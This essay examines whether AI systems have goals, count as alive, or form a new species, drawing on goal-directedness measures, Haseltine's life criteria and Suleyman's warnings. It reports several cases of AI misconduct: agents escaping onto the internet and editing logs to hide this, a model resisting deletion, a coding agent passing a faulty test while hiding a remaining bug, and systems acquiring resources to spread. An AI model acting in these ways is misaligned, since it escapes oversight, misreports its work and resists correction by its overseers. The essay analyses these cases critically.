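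A further experiment can distinguish what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants only as a means. Suppose the experimenter changes the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, a series of such interventions identifies every decision in a system and the outcome that each one serves. One assumption is that each agent always chooses the best available option, which no animal or language model does.

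The method's results also depend on which parts of a system the experimenter chooses to describe. One common design for reinforcement learning has an "actor" that picks actions and a "critic" that estimates how much reward each will bring. A detailed description of this design yields two agents, one following advice and the other trying to give accurate advice, while a coarse description yields a single agent seeking reward. The method also wrongly treats a person and a robot as a single agent when they share exactly the same goal. This makes it awkward to apply to AI assistants, whose developers want them to share their users' goals.

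Kenton and colleagues say that most programs trained by reinforcement learning aren't agents on this definition, because they stop adapting once training ends. They instead count the whole training process as the agent, since it would have produced a different program in a different environment. Language models complicate this, because people can tell them about a change. If someone adds a note to the project files saying that the "save" command now deletes everything, a good coding agent will stop using the command, even though its weights stay the same. One could object that the agent has only received different text, and that the rule linking text to action hasn't changed. But we could describe a person who reads the note in the same way, and Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because it is so easy to tell them that the consequences of their actions have changed.

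### Scoring a goal against chance

The causal test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score, which measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random:

score = average of [ln P(action | it pursues the goal) − ln P(action | chance)]

The average is over what the system actually does, and the scores for a series of choices are added together. The first probability depends on how a system with that goal would behave, which depends on how competent it is. For each level of success, the method uses the most random behaviour that would achieve it, which adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of skill. It then uses the level that best predicts what the system does.

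Suppose a system chooses once between left and right, there is cheese on the left, and it picks left 90% of the time. The best hypothesis of this kind gives left a probability of 0.9, and chance gives it 0.5. The score is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

A system that always picks left scores ln 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. One that picks at random scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, which scores only 0.19. They interpret the score as the strength of the evidence for a goal. For example, nine lefts in ten trials are about 40 times as probable for a system that goes left 90% of the time as for one that picks at random.

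A system that avoided the cheese 90% of the time would also score 0.37, because its behavior would be just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because avoiding something so reliably isn't accidental either, though they note that a minus sign could distinguish avoiding the cheese from seeking it.

If the cheese is always on the left, the score can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from a mouse that likes turning left. In MacDermott and colleagues' version, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse can see where it is. A mouse that always turned left would get the cheese half the time, and its score for wanting cheese would fall to 0.

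They also prove that a system always scores 0 for an outcome it can't affect. A base model in training, for example, can't affect the text it is learning to predict.

### Thermostats and giant tables

These definitions may attribute goals to too many things. The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in 1979 that even a thermostat can be said to have beliefs, and many people think any theory that implies this should be rejected. Interpretationists can use Lederman and Mahowald's criteria to exclude the thermostat. The explanation that a metal strip bends as it cools and closes a switch is as easy to use as the explanation that the thermostat wants the room warm. It is also more accurate, because it predicts what will happen if someone puts a lamp under the thermostat.

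The two formal tests give different results for the thermostat. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on in a cold room, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with its designers, who would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a thermostat that always switched correctly could get the maximum score, but that is only ln 2, or about 0.69, for each on-or-off decision. For a choice among 30 legal chess moves, the maximum is ln 30, or about 3.4. On this view, a thermostat therefore has a goal, but its behaviour can provide very little evidence of one.

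Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, is more inclined to speak of agency when a system adapts robustly across many environments in pursuit of coherent goals. A thermostat doesn't adapt in this way, and a chess program pursues its goal well but only in chess. A language model works in many settings, but an irrelevant feature of the prompt may change its behaviour.

The philosopher Ned Block raised a harder case in 1981, a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. When someone types a remark, it finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would talk as well as a person, but only by looking things up. Nobody could build it, because there are too many conversations to store. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of 100 tokens. Even if only ten continuations made sense at each point, the machine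 would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

That answers anyone who suspects that existing models are such tables, but the table is still a problem for interpretationism as a definition. ELIZA fails Lederman and Mahowald's criteria because it has so few stock replies that someone could use them to predict what it will say. Block's table is far too large for that, so the only usable way to predict it would be to suppose that it has beliefs and desires, and a consistent interpretationist should accept that it does. A representationalist can say that it has none, because it only stores replies and nothing in it represents an aim. Kenton and colleagues' treatment of the thermostat suggests a third answer, that the agent is the table together with the people who wrote it. This seems the most natural answer, since those people worked out what to reply.

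### Many goals for one behaviour

The goal of a coding agent that fixes a bug and gets the tests to pass might be the working program, the passing tests or the user's approval. All three goals predict the same actions as long as these outcomes occur together. MacDermott and colleagues prove more generally that if a system can influence next week's outcome only through tomorrow's, it will score at least as high for wanting tomorrow's outcome as for wanting next week's. The score alone therefore can't distinguish a means from an end.

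They found a related problem in a simulation. A program had to cross a grid of 4 by 10 squares to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blew it towards the edge. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the score of the best strategy for reaching it fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of aiming for it. They also had a neural network search for the goal that best explained the program's behaviour, and the score for that goal stayed between about 32 and 35. The program always headed for the nearest of the goal squares, so a goal of reaching only those squares predicted its path better than the goal it had been set.

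An experimenter can often separate the candidate goals, the way Kenton and colleagues separate the mouse's position from the cheese. For example, an experimenter could give the coding agent a faulty test that passes while the bug remains. If the agent stops there without mentioning the bug, its goal was probably to pass the test. Some goals may explain the system's behavior equally well in every such experiment. Dennett would say that there is then no further fact about which goal the system has, while a representationalist would look for the answer inside the system.

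The score also depends on which goals researchers test. If they allow any goal, every system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the highest score, because it does exactly what it would do if its goal were to take those actions. For this reason MacDermott and colleagues say there is little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. They avoid the problem by scoring only outcomes, such as where the program ends up. But if a system aims at an outcome that nobody thought to measure, its score will be misleadingly low. A score also applies only to the situations in which researchers measured it, and two nearly identical systems can get very different scores if an early choice leads them into different surroundings. MacDermott and colleagues think that understanding the algorithms a network has learned could help with both problems, by showing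 which outcomes to test and whether the system would pursue the same goal in new situations.

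## The claim that AI is a new form of life

A thermostat has a goal in the broad sense, but nobody thinks it is alive. In 2026 some scientists made the separate claim that AI is alive. *A New Form Of Life* (Haseltine, 2026), an essay in the magazine Noema, makes the most direct case for this claim. William Haseltine, a former Harvard Medical School professor who has founded several biotechnology companies, thinks his conclusion follows from ordinary biology.

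### Haseltine's four properties

Haseltine defines a living system as one that reproduces, creates variants, selects among them, and uses energy from its environment to do so. He starts from the origin of life, when some molecules began to copy themselves. The better copiers became more common, and the population changed when the environment did. His definition doesn't require carbon, cells or a nervous system because this process doesn't require them.

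Yeni Özgür Politika's *Yapay zeka ikinci yaşam formu mu?*, a Turkish-language newspaper article about the essay, describes how he applies the four properties to AI. People can copy a trained model's weights onto new hardware within minutes, which he likens to cell division. Different data, designs and training methods produce variants, some deliberately and some by accident. The variants that do well at tasks survive and the others disappear. All of them run on electricity, and he traces its energy back to the sun.

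Haseltine argues that needing a data centre and other human-built machines doesn't disqualify AI from being alive. He compares it to a virus, which he counts as alive even though it needs a cell. A chemist can assemble a virus's genome from ordinary chemicals, and on its own the strand does nothing. Inside a cell, it directs the cell's machinery to make copies of it, errors accumulate, and some variants persist. He also points out that people would die without air and food.

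He is right that dependence alone proves nothing. Antikythera's *Survival* also argues that no life is self-sufficient, since building a body takes matter and running it takes energy. But a bacterium that depends on sugar still swims to it and digests it, so we also need to know how much a model does for itself to get and use what it depends on.

In *Kunstig intelligens er en ny form for liv* (2026), Jarle Breivik, a professor at the University of Oslo, reaches Haseltine's conclusion by arguing from the nature of information. He describes information as a physical pattern that solves a problem by fitting another pattern, as a key opens a door that would otherwise take a lot of force. Genes and the things people learn are both such patterns. He argues that if human culture and technology belong to evolution, the rise of AI is a stage in evolution too.

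### Life as computation

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, has a more detailed theory, which starts from the question of how a machine could reproduce. A machine with internal parts can't act as a template for its own copy the way a crystal can. Around 1950 the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how such a machine could still build a copy of itself. Machine A reads a tape of instructions and builds whatever they describe. Machine B copies the tape. If the tape describes A and B, they produce a second complete set of machines and tape, and any change to the tape passes to the next generation.

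Cells turned out to work this way. DNA serves as the tape, an enzyme called DNA polymerase copies it, and ribosomes build proteins from its instructions. In *Is Life a Form of Computation?*, Agüera y Arcas reports that von Neumann's design first ran on a computer in 1994 and took 63 billion steps to make one copy.

Antikythera's *Origins*, a chapter of the book *What Is Intelligence?*, concludes that life is computation, whatever does the computing. It defines life as "self-modifying computronium arising from selection for dynamic stability". Computronium is matter arranged so that it can compute. Something is dynamically stable if it lasts by rebuilding, repairing or copying itself. A strain of bacteria, for example, can last for as long as it keeps reproducing, while a stone sculpture relies on its hardness and slowly wears away.

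Software can be alive under this definition, but not every program is. Agüera y Arcas says that hardware and software generally can't reproduce, heal or evolve on their own, because engineers avoid code that rewrites itself. His example is that apps don't write new versions of themselves. (Coding agents can now write new versions of apps, though usually because someone asked them to.) He prefers to treat people and their technology together as one living system, which does grow and evolve. Walker, in *AI Is Life*, also holds that technology is life and not a replacement for it. Both views fit the claim that AI is part of life on Earth better than Haseltine's claim that it is a second form of life.

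### The four properties in a real model

DeepSeek-R1 is a useful test case because the Chinese company DeepSeek published its weights in 2025 and described how it made them. The company started from the 671 billion weights of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained them further, largely by reinforcement learning. It also used R1 to produce training examples for six smaller models, each based on Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama.

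**Reproduction.** Copying R1 means copying a very large file of numbers. An engineer types a command, or sets up a program that starts another copy when more users arrive. In von Neumann's terms, the file is a tape without machine A to build a chip or machine B to copy the tape. An agent system with the right permissions could run the copy command, but it would still rely on copying tools and computers that others had built.

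The copies are also identical, and they normally leave no descendants. When DeepSeek trains a new version, it starts from one stored file, not from any of the thousands of copies answering questions. Haseltine's comparison with cell division therefore combines two separate processes, copying a model, which produces no variants, and training, which does.

**Variation.** Models vary mostly because developers change the data, the design or the training method. Genetic mutations occur whether or not they would be useful, whereas training favours changes that improve the model's score. A model trained further from the resulting weights also starts with what its predecessor learned. Modern Darwinian theory doesn't work this way, but Haseltine's definition doesn't specify where variants must come from.

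Selection also needs inheritance, or the success of one generation would make no difference to the next. R1 inherited from V3-Base by starting with its weights. The six smaller models were trained on R1's outputs, which looks more like teaching. But biological inheritance doesn't always run from parent to offspring either. Bacteria swap genes, and Agüera y Arcas notes that a quarter of the cow genome consists of copies of one piece of DNA that has jumped between species many times. A new model can also be trained from random weights, in which case it inherits its predecessor's design and training recipe but not the weights.

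AI models undergo a kind of selection, because developers release only a few of the versions they test and customers then decide which ones stay in use. Haseltine himself wrote in an earlier article, *How Agentic AI Is Challenging the Boundaries of Life, Intelligence and Innovation*, that biology selects for survival while AI systems optimise for goals that their creators define. A market blurs this contrast a little, because no single person decides which model millions of people will use.

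**Energy.** R1 does nothing to obtain electricity. Power companies supply it, and whoever runs the model pays for it. A toaster uses energy too, so using energy is little evidence of life unless the energy goes into reproduction or upkeep. Hossaini describes organisms as systems that harness energy from their surroundings to maintain and reproduce themselves. R1's electricity goes into calculating the next token, and technicians replace the chips that fail. A defender could say that a model obtains its electricity by being useful, much as a cow gets feed by giving milk. But the cow also has to eat and digest the feed, and its body turns some of it into new tissue.

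### Programs that copied themselves

Software can evolve, however. Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a virtual computer in which programs competed for memory and processor time. He wrote one program, 80 instructions long, that copied itself into free memory. The system introduced random errors, and when memory filled up it removed the oldest programs and those that malfunctioned most. Programs that copied themselves faster left more descendants, without Ray selecting them. Parasites only 45 instructions long soon appeared. They had lost their own copying code and used a neighbour's.

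Avida, a later system, gives each program its own memory and lets experimenters reward useful calculations with extra processor time. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues reported that 23 of 50 populations had evolved the ability to perform the hardest of nine logical operations, although the first program could perform none of them. The experimenters decided what to reward, as AI developers do, but each program copied itself, and nobody examined the programs to choose which would reproduce.

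Ray had to write the first self-copying program by hand. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) studied how such programs could arise without anyone writing the first one. In its system, bff, thousands of tapes start with 64 random bytes each. Only seven of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, so a tape starts with fewer than two instructions on average. The computer repeatedly picks two tapes at random, joins them, runs them as a single program that can rewrite itself, and separates them again. In one run, little happened for about 15 million interactions, and then tapes that copy themselves took over. Complex copiers emerged even when the researchers turned off random mutation, because short pieces of code that happened to produce more code combined into longer ones.

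Ray's 80-instruction program fits Haseltine's four properties of life better than DeepSeek-R1 does. It copied itself, varied through copying errors and survived by competing. It relied on Ray for electricity, but it competed for processor time, which was its closest equivalent to food. If this comparison is right, being alive in Haseltine's sense has little to do with intelligence.

### NASA's working definition

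Many astrobiologists define life as a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution. People call this NASA's definition, though NASA never officially adopted it. The biochemist Gerald Joyce, who often gets credit for it, told Mullen that it came out of a panel's discussions around 1992 (*Forming a Definition for Life*, 2013).

The word "chemical" excludes AI, but the panel chose it to suit NASA's purposes. The panel discussed whether life could consist of bits in a computer, but concentrated on chemistry because NASA didn't expect to find supercomputers on Mars. Someone with a different purpose can drop the word without making a factual error.

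Joyce says "self-sustaining" refers to information rather than food and energy: the system must contain all the information it needs to evolve. A virus, Haseltine's main example of life, therefore doesn't count as life on its own under this definition, because it needs a host cell to evolve. The virus and the cell together do meet the requirement.

Joyce's other example is even closer to AI. Biologists can make RNA evolve in a test tube by adding proteins that copy it. Joyce says the RNA isn't alive, because those proteins evolved elsewhere and can't evolve in the tube. He compares this to a puppet show whose puppeteer handles all the information offstage. R1 resembles the RNA, since the training program, the chip designs and the engineers' judgement all lie outside its weights. We could count the puppeteer as part of the system, but Joyce says the puppeteer must then be evolving too. People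 evolve, so people and AI together might meet his definition. But people met it before they had AI, so counting the two together doesn't give us a second form of life.

AI does better on the requirement that life be "capable" of evolution. Joyce's laboratory has made an RNA system that contains all the information it needs to evolve, but he hesitates to call it alive because it hasn't evolved any new functions. New generations of language models regularly acquire new abilities. They still depend on people, but that could change. If AI systems designed, trained and chose their successors, and made the chips they run on, the requirement that life be "self-sustaining" would no longer exclude them.

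### Bananas, viruses and cars

The critics mainly object that people copy, vary, select and power AI systems. One good reply is that farmers do much of this for crops. Supermarket bananas have no working seeds, so growers propagate them from offshoots and choose which variety to plant. A banana plant is still alive, so human copying and selection can't be enough to disqualify AI. But the grower doesn't have to assemble the new plant. It grows its own roots and leaves and makes its own sugar from sunlight, and R1 does nothing comparable.

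A virus is a closer match because its genome only sets off the copying, and the cell does almost all the work. A defender of Haseltine could say that a useful model also sets off its own copying, with people doing the work. But people copy anything they find useful. Factories make copies of a car, engineers vary the design, buyers select among the results and the engine burns fuel. If prompting people to do the work is enough, cars have all four properties. Agüera y Arcas comes close to accepting this when he points out that there are more phones every year and that their cracked screens often get repaired. Haseltine would have to accept it too, or find a fifth property that models have and cars lack. He does say that AI systems adapt and act, but acting has more to do with agency than with life.

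The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scientists disagree about whether viruses are alive. Even a completely successful comparison between AI and viruses would therefore only place AI among the disputed cases.

### What the definition decides

The encyclopedia warns against settling such questions simply by choosing a definition. Defining swans as white birds with long necks would include storks and exclude Australia's black swans. Definitions of life have similar problems. Mules can't reproduce, so a definition that requires each individual to do so excludes them. This is partly why Joyce applies his definition to whole populations.

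The same fact can even count towards AI being alive on one definition and against it on another. In an article excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Defining life* (2019), John Loike and Robert Pollack say life requires a genetic code that allows for reproduction, natural selection and individual mortality. They conclude that robots aren't alive, because robots can copy themselves but don't undergo natural selection. A model is also hard to call mortal because, as Belrose pointed out, people can restore it from a backup. Haseltine regards this as a kind of practical immortality and counts it among the new life form's strengths. If life requires autopoiesis, being restorable makes no difference, because a model doesn't produce its own parts.

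R1 can't obtain its own electricity, whichever definition we choose. Whether AI could spread out of control depends mainly on which of the four jobs people still do and whether they could stop doing them. Seedless bananas would probably die out in most places if growers abandoned them, while influenza spreads despite our efforts to stop it, and this difference doesn't depend on which is more clearly alive. Being alive wouldn't give a model goals either, since influenza meets all of Haseltine's conditions without planning anything.

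## The claim that AI is a new species

Most people who call AI a new species mean that AI systems may come to act independently of people, and perhaps against them. Haseltine instead asks whether AI meets a definition of life. The best-known person to use the phrase is Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who also insists that today's models don't want anything.

### Who uses the phrase

Suleyman introduced the idea in a TED talk in April 2024. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Microsoft Executive Says AI Is a “New Kind of Digital Species”* (2024), he said we should understand AI as "something like a new digital species", but asked the audience not to take this too literally. He predicted that people would come to see these systems as companions and partners. McKay's *AI as a "New Digital Species"* reports that he called the phrase "just an analogy" and explained that "tool" suggests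 something wholly under human control, which AI no longer quite was. He hoped the comparison would help people contain AI.

In September 2026, Suleyman told the BBC that a company is in effect "seeding a new silicon species" if it gives AI systems their own goals, money and assets (Hunt, 2026, *Mustafa Suleyman warns AI could become 1 silicon species*). He expected such a species to compete with people for resources even if it "cares about humanity and loves us". In 2024 he had called existing AI a new species, but he now used the term for something that companies could still decide not to make.

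Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the Guardian in October 2026, "Now we're creating alien beings". *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton thinks we have only a couple of years to adapt. He estimates a 10% to 20% risk that AI will cause human extinction within the next few decades. He says this isn't a specific prediction, but that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The phrase "alien beings" doesn't imply anything about descent or populations, since an alien being could be the only one of its kind.

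Some people mean the claim literally. A University of Houston series about machines states that "a new non-carbon-based species has emerged on earth". In *The human biological advantage over AI*, Stewart (2024) connects Suleyman's phrase with the idea that AI will succeed us and take over leadership of the universe. He rejects that idea because he thinks a sustainable ethics requires a central nervous system, through which a being can feel the effects of its actions. But Suleyman wasn't proposing a successor. He told Axios in 2025 that AI should keep humans "at the top of the food chain" (*Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*).

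### Suleyman's essay

The day before those news reports, Suleyman published an essay, *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026). He opens by denying that AIs have "innate preferences or underlying motivations" and calling them "internally hollow". A few paragraphs later, he warns that one way of developing AI would create "a synthetic species with unprecedented intelligence and capability".

Suleyman is criticising Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave and is used in its training. Anthropic says there that it isn't sure whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning something whose welfare matters for its own sake. It also encourages Claude to keep a clear sense of what it values. Suleyman thinks a model trained on such ideas would act as if it had a right to certain freedoms, and that we might then be unable to control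 it.

Both of his statements can be true if motivation depends on training. A base model has no innate reason to prefer to be kept running. But if developers train it on thousands of conversations in which an assistant objects to being deleted, it will probably object too, and it might try to stop the deletion if someone connects it to a company's servers. On this reading, Suleyman is saying that models don't come with motivations and that developers shouldn't add any. The experiments on emergent misalignment give him some support, since training on flawed code also changed how models answered questions unrelated to code.

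Anthropic has already trained Claude on this document, as Suleyman emphasises. If such training produces motivations, Claude may already have some, which would make his opening statement false of one of the leading models. If it produces only talk about having values, he needs a reason to expect that talk to lead to resistance. His best answer is probably that a system's behaviour is what makes it dangerous, whatever is going on inside it. But a system that reliably acts to protect its freedom has a goal in the broad sense. And if he gives that answer, he can't use today's models' lack of an inner life as evidence that they are safe.

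His main example raises a second difficulty. He describes an incident in which about 1,200 agents, told to maximise their score on a benchmark, broke out onto the internet and edited their logs to hide what they had done. He asks readers to imagine the same agents believing that people had violated their rights. Such a belief might well make things worse, but by his account the agents escaped while pursuing a goal that people had set. Keeping models free of human-like ideas about themselves would therefore remove only one of the ways they might get out of control.

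Suleyman has a stronger argument when he says that Claude's remarks about its own moral status aren't evidence, because Anthropic trained it to make them. The same reasoning applies to denials. In a 2025 essay that Willison quotes, Suleyman proposed building AI that doesn't claim to have feelings such as shame, jealousy or a "desire to compete". If developers trained a model not to claim that it wants to compete, without also training it not to compete, they would lose a warning sign.

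He has also changed his mind about how to describe these systems, or at least his emphasis. In the 2024 talk he said that calling AI mainly maths or code was like calling people mainly carbon and water, which is true but "completely misses the point". "Sequence completion engines" is the kind of description he was criticizing then.

### What would count as an AI species?

Biologists have proposed more than twenty definitions of a species, and four influential ones give different results for language models. The example is again the DeepSeek family, which consists of V3-Base, its descendant R1, and the smaller Qwen and Llama models trained on R1's outputs.

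We first have to decide what corresponds to an organism. Since running copies of R1 normally leave no descendants, the best candidate is a stored version of the weights, which engineers can train further. The population would then be all the stored versions, including those modified by outside programmers. We could count identical copies as one individual, just as the ecologist Daniel Janzen argued in 1977 that dandelions that grew asexually from one original seed are, in evolutionary terms, a single individual spread over many places.

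The definition most people learn at school comes from the biologist Ernst Mayr, who in 1942 defined species as groups of populations that interbreed, or could, and are reproductively isolated from other groups. Horses and donkeys count as separate species because their offspring, mules, are almost always sterile. The nearest thing to interbreeding among language models is merging, in which an engineer combines the weights of two models. In the simplest version, the engineer averages them:

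new weight = ½ × (weight in model A) + ½ × (weight in model B)

If a weight is 0.8 in one model and 0.4 in the other, it becomes 0.6 in the merged model. This often works well when both models started from the same base model, but averaging the weights of two models that started from different random numbers usually produces nonsense. Descendants of one base model can therefore combine with one another but not easily with other models, which is close to Mayr's definition of a species. The comparison ends there, because engineers do the combining and most models are never merged. But failing Mayr's test wouldn't rule out AI as a species, since his definition also doesn't apply to bacteria, which reproduce without sex.

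The biologist Kevin de Queiroz defines a species as a lineage of populations evolving separately from others. He thinks many of the competing definitions mistake a sign of separation for separation itself. As two populations separate, they may come to look different, live in different places and lose the ability to interbreed, but these changes can happen in any order. In our example, the line of descent runs from V3-Base to R1 through the weights. This line isn't fully separate from others, because the small models inherited their weights from Qwen or Llama and some of their behaviour from R1.

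Training on a rival's outputs is therefore hard to classify. Biological lineages can survive some mixing, as oaks do, and young songbirds learn songs from neighbours without joining their family. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to favour owls, though generally not when the two had different base models. Some traits seem to pass only between closely related models, but ordinary skills and habits, such as R1's way of working through a maths problem, pass easily to models from other families. Whether two model families count as separate lineages depends on whether we trace the weights or the behaviour.

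Michael Ghiselin, a biologist, and David Hull, a philosopher, argued in the 1970s that a species is a single historical thing and that organisms are parts of it, much as cells are parts of a body. On this view, animals exactly like tigers that evolved on another planet wouldn't be tigers, because they would share no history with ours, whereas any atom with 79 protons is gold wherever it came from. V3-Base and its descendants fit this idea fairly well, since they have a beginning, a traceable history and perhaps one day an end. Backups cause no special problem, because a plant's lineage also continues while its seeds are in storage. A merged model might count as a hybrid.

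"AI" as a whole fits this view poorly. Companies often start new models from fresh random numbers, so the weights of a DeepSeek model and a Google model have no common ancestor. In this respect "AI" is like "flying animals", a group that includes bats, birds and bees. We could instead trace the models' designs back to the transformer, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. But then the individuals would be designs, and some translation programs would belong to the same species as ChatGPT.

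Richard Boyd, another philosopher, defined species more loosely, as groups whose members share a cluster of traits that tend to occur together because of common causes. No single trait is essential, so a three-legged tiger without stripes is still a tiger. Interbreeding, shared patterns of growth and similar surroundings keep most tigers alike. Chatbots from different companies also have a lot in common, including their polite manner and some of the phrases they often use, because their developers use similar designs, train on much of the same text and want to please the same sort of customer. This makes language models a more coherent group than "AI", the term Bender objects to. But Boyd meant his account to cover kinds outside biology too, so a group can fit it without being a species. Cars, for example, share a cluster of traits because of physics, roads and safety laws.

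If anything in AI counts as a species, then, it is the descendants of one set of weights. Competing companies would make many such species. Anyone who warns of a single silicon species competing with humanity needs a further reason to expect these species to be on the same side.

### Does being like a species mean competing?

The warning often depends on a short argument by analogy:

1. Species compete for resources.
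2. AI is like a species.
3. So AI will compete with us for resources.

An analogy of this kind supports only conclusions that depend on the shared feature. Whales are shaped like fish, so we can expect them to move through water easily, but their shape gives us no reason to expect gills. We have to find the feature that makes organisms compete and ask whether AI has it.

The first premise is also too general. In experiments published in 1934, the biologist Georgii Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal, on the same food, and one of them died out. When he paired the loser with a third species that fed mainly in a different part of the tube, both survived. Ecologists describe such cases with an equation for the growth of one population in the presence of another:

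dN/dt = r × N × (1 − (N + α × M) / K)

N is the size of the first population, M the size of the second, r the first population's maximum growth rate, and K the number its surroundings could support if it were alone. α measures how much each member of the second population reduces what is available to the first. We can't work out α just from knowing that the second population is a species. If K is 100, M stays at 60 and α is 0.5, the first population levels off at 70. If α is 0, the second population has no effect and the first reaches 100. If α is −0.5, the second population helps the first, as bees help apple trees, and the first reaches 130.

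In 2024, Suleyman said that AI systems resemble us in using our languages and having memory, personality and creativity, but these similarities don't show whether AI would compete with us either. Grass has none of these traits and competes for light, while a pet dog has memory and personality and gets most of its food from people. Descent isn't enough to make something a competitor, since wheat has descendants and we devote huge areas of land to it because it feeds us.

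A better candidate is selection for taking resources. If systems copy themselves with variations, and those that take more energy and computing power leave more copies, those systems will become more common. Gil, an investor, makes this argument in *ai safety technology vs species threats*. Gil thinks that AI is a tool for now, but that it would become a form of digital life once it could write improved versions of itself. Most of these versions might be harmless, but the "greedy" ones would reproduce more successfully. Developers' efforts to instil good values might then matter less than what helped a system spread. Robots would complete the change, because AI would no longer depend on people to mine its minerals and build its power stations. People and AI would then have to settle who got a lithium mine, or whether to use land for farms or data centres.

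*The Limits to AIs*, an essay on Substack, describes how AI could displace people without any fighting. AI systems would run on solar power and need land for panels, so people would risk losing land they need for crops.

These scenarios depend on AI systems spreading by acquiring resources, which today's models don't do. People decide how many copies of R1 to run, so a model spreads mainly by being useful or appealing to whoever pays for it. Selection by people can have bad results (a flattering chatbot may do better than an honest one), but it doesn't directly reward a model for taking electricity that nobody wanted it to have. This could change if a system had money and assets, as in Suleyman's warning. If it earned money and spent it on running more copies of itself, it would spread by acquiring resources, even without robots. It might still earn the money by doing useful work, in which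 case α could be positive or negative.

Suleyman's claim that such a system would compete however much it loved us is too strong. A parent who needs food as much as a child does may still give the child the last of it. A system that cared about people could likewise limit what it took. He could answer that among many such systems, those that limited themselves would be outcompeted by those that didn't. That is a serious argument, but it relies on selection between systems, which isn't part of his remark. There is also an argument that almost any ambitious goal gives a system reason to acquire resources, whether or not evolution gave it a drive to do so. If that is right, the comparison with species isn't needed to show that AI might compete with us.

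### Tools, culture and companies

McKay objected in 2024 that "digital species" implies a self-determination that AI lacks, since people build and adjust everything it does. He thought AI systems were extraordinarily sophisticated tools. That was a reasonable description of the chatbots of the time, but it fits less well now that an agent system may take hundreds of steps nobody has reviewed. People still start these systems, however, and can usually limit what they can access.

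Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, have developed this objection much further. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they say that utopian and dystopian forecasts both tend to treat AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They prefer to compare it with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades as people worked out how to use them, though they don't mean that AI is unimportant or easy to predict. They distinguish a system's ability to do something from its power to do it in the world, and argue that people largely decide how much power to hand over. For example, a company can let an agent draft payments without letting it send them. Treating AI as a species makes loss of control seem to follow from intelligence, which draws attention away from such choices. Their argument is weaker if competition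 pushes companies to give up these limits, or if agents find ways around them.

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, who work in political science, psychology, statistics and sociology, reject the picture for a different reason. In a 2025 *Science* article, they describe large models as a cultural and social technology. Gopnik's comparison with libraries was about whether a model has beliefs of its own. The article adds a comparison with markets and bureaucracies, which also turn what huge numbers of people know into a form that others can use. A price, for instance, summarises much of what buyers want and sellers can supply, though no one person knows it all. On this view, a chatbot gives each user access to a summary of what other people have written, and we should ask how it changes the distribution of knowledge and power, as historians ask about printing.

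This view explains well where a model's abilities come from. It also helps correct the description of models as alien, since the systems Hinton calls aliens learned from human writing such as recipes, court judgments and arguments on Reddit. But a social technology isn't necessarily passive. Markets have caused famines and crashes that nobody intended, and a bureaucracy may keep pursuing a target long after the target has stopped making sense. A model is more like a bureaucracy than a book when a harness lets it act on its summary of human knowledge.

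Critics also complain that such language hides the companies responsible. Kara Williams and Mayu Tobin-Miyaji of EPIC, an American privacy organisation, discuss human-like descriptions of chatbots rather than the word "species". They say that treating these systems as autonomous draws attention away from the developers who should answer for the harm the systems cause (*A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, 2026). They would rather people say that a chatbot "produced inconsistent outputs" than that it "changed its mind", and they want the law to treat chatbots as products whose makers are liable. They also say that AI firms exaggerate how capable and independent their systems are to sell them. Their evidence that the systems can do little has dated quickly, but the case for liability doesn't depend on it, because a very capable product can still be dangerous.

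Their complaint applies well to a sentence like "a new species is competing for our electricity". Data centres use electricity that households could use, but so do aluminium smelters, and companies decided to build both. The complaint applies less well to Suleyman's warning, because he says who is doing the seeding. He names Anthropic, a competitor of Microsoft, in his essay. Calling something an animal doesn't necessarily excuse anybody either. If a tiger escapes from a private zoo, courts in many countries will hold the owner liable even if the owner was careful.

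Defenders of the phrase can say that most of these objections miss the point, because people who use it as a metaphor aren't making a biological claim. They can compare it to calling a storm angry, which isn't a claim about psychology, so a psychological objection would be pedantic. Microsoft AI's *What is AI anyway?* also calls the phrase a metaphor. It warns that AI may become highly capable and act without waiting for instructions, and that the word "tool" makes both easy to forget.

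This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the definitions of Mayr or Hull refute Suleyman. But a metaphor used as a warning should still give people accurate expectations. People who call a storm angry don't plan for it as if it had motives, whereas Suleyman concludes from his comparison that the new species will "no doubt" compete with us. The example of the loving parent suggests that capability and independence alone don't support that conclusion.

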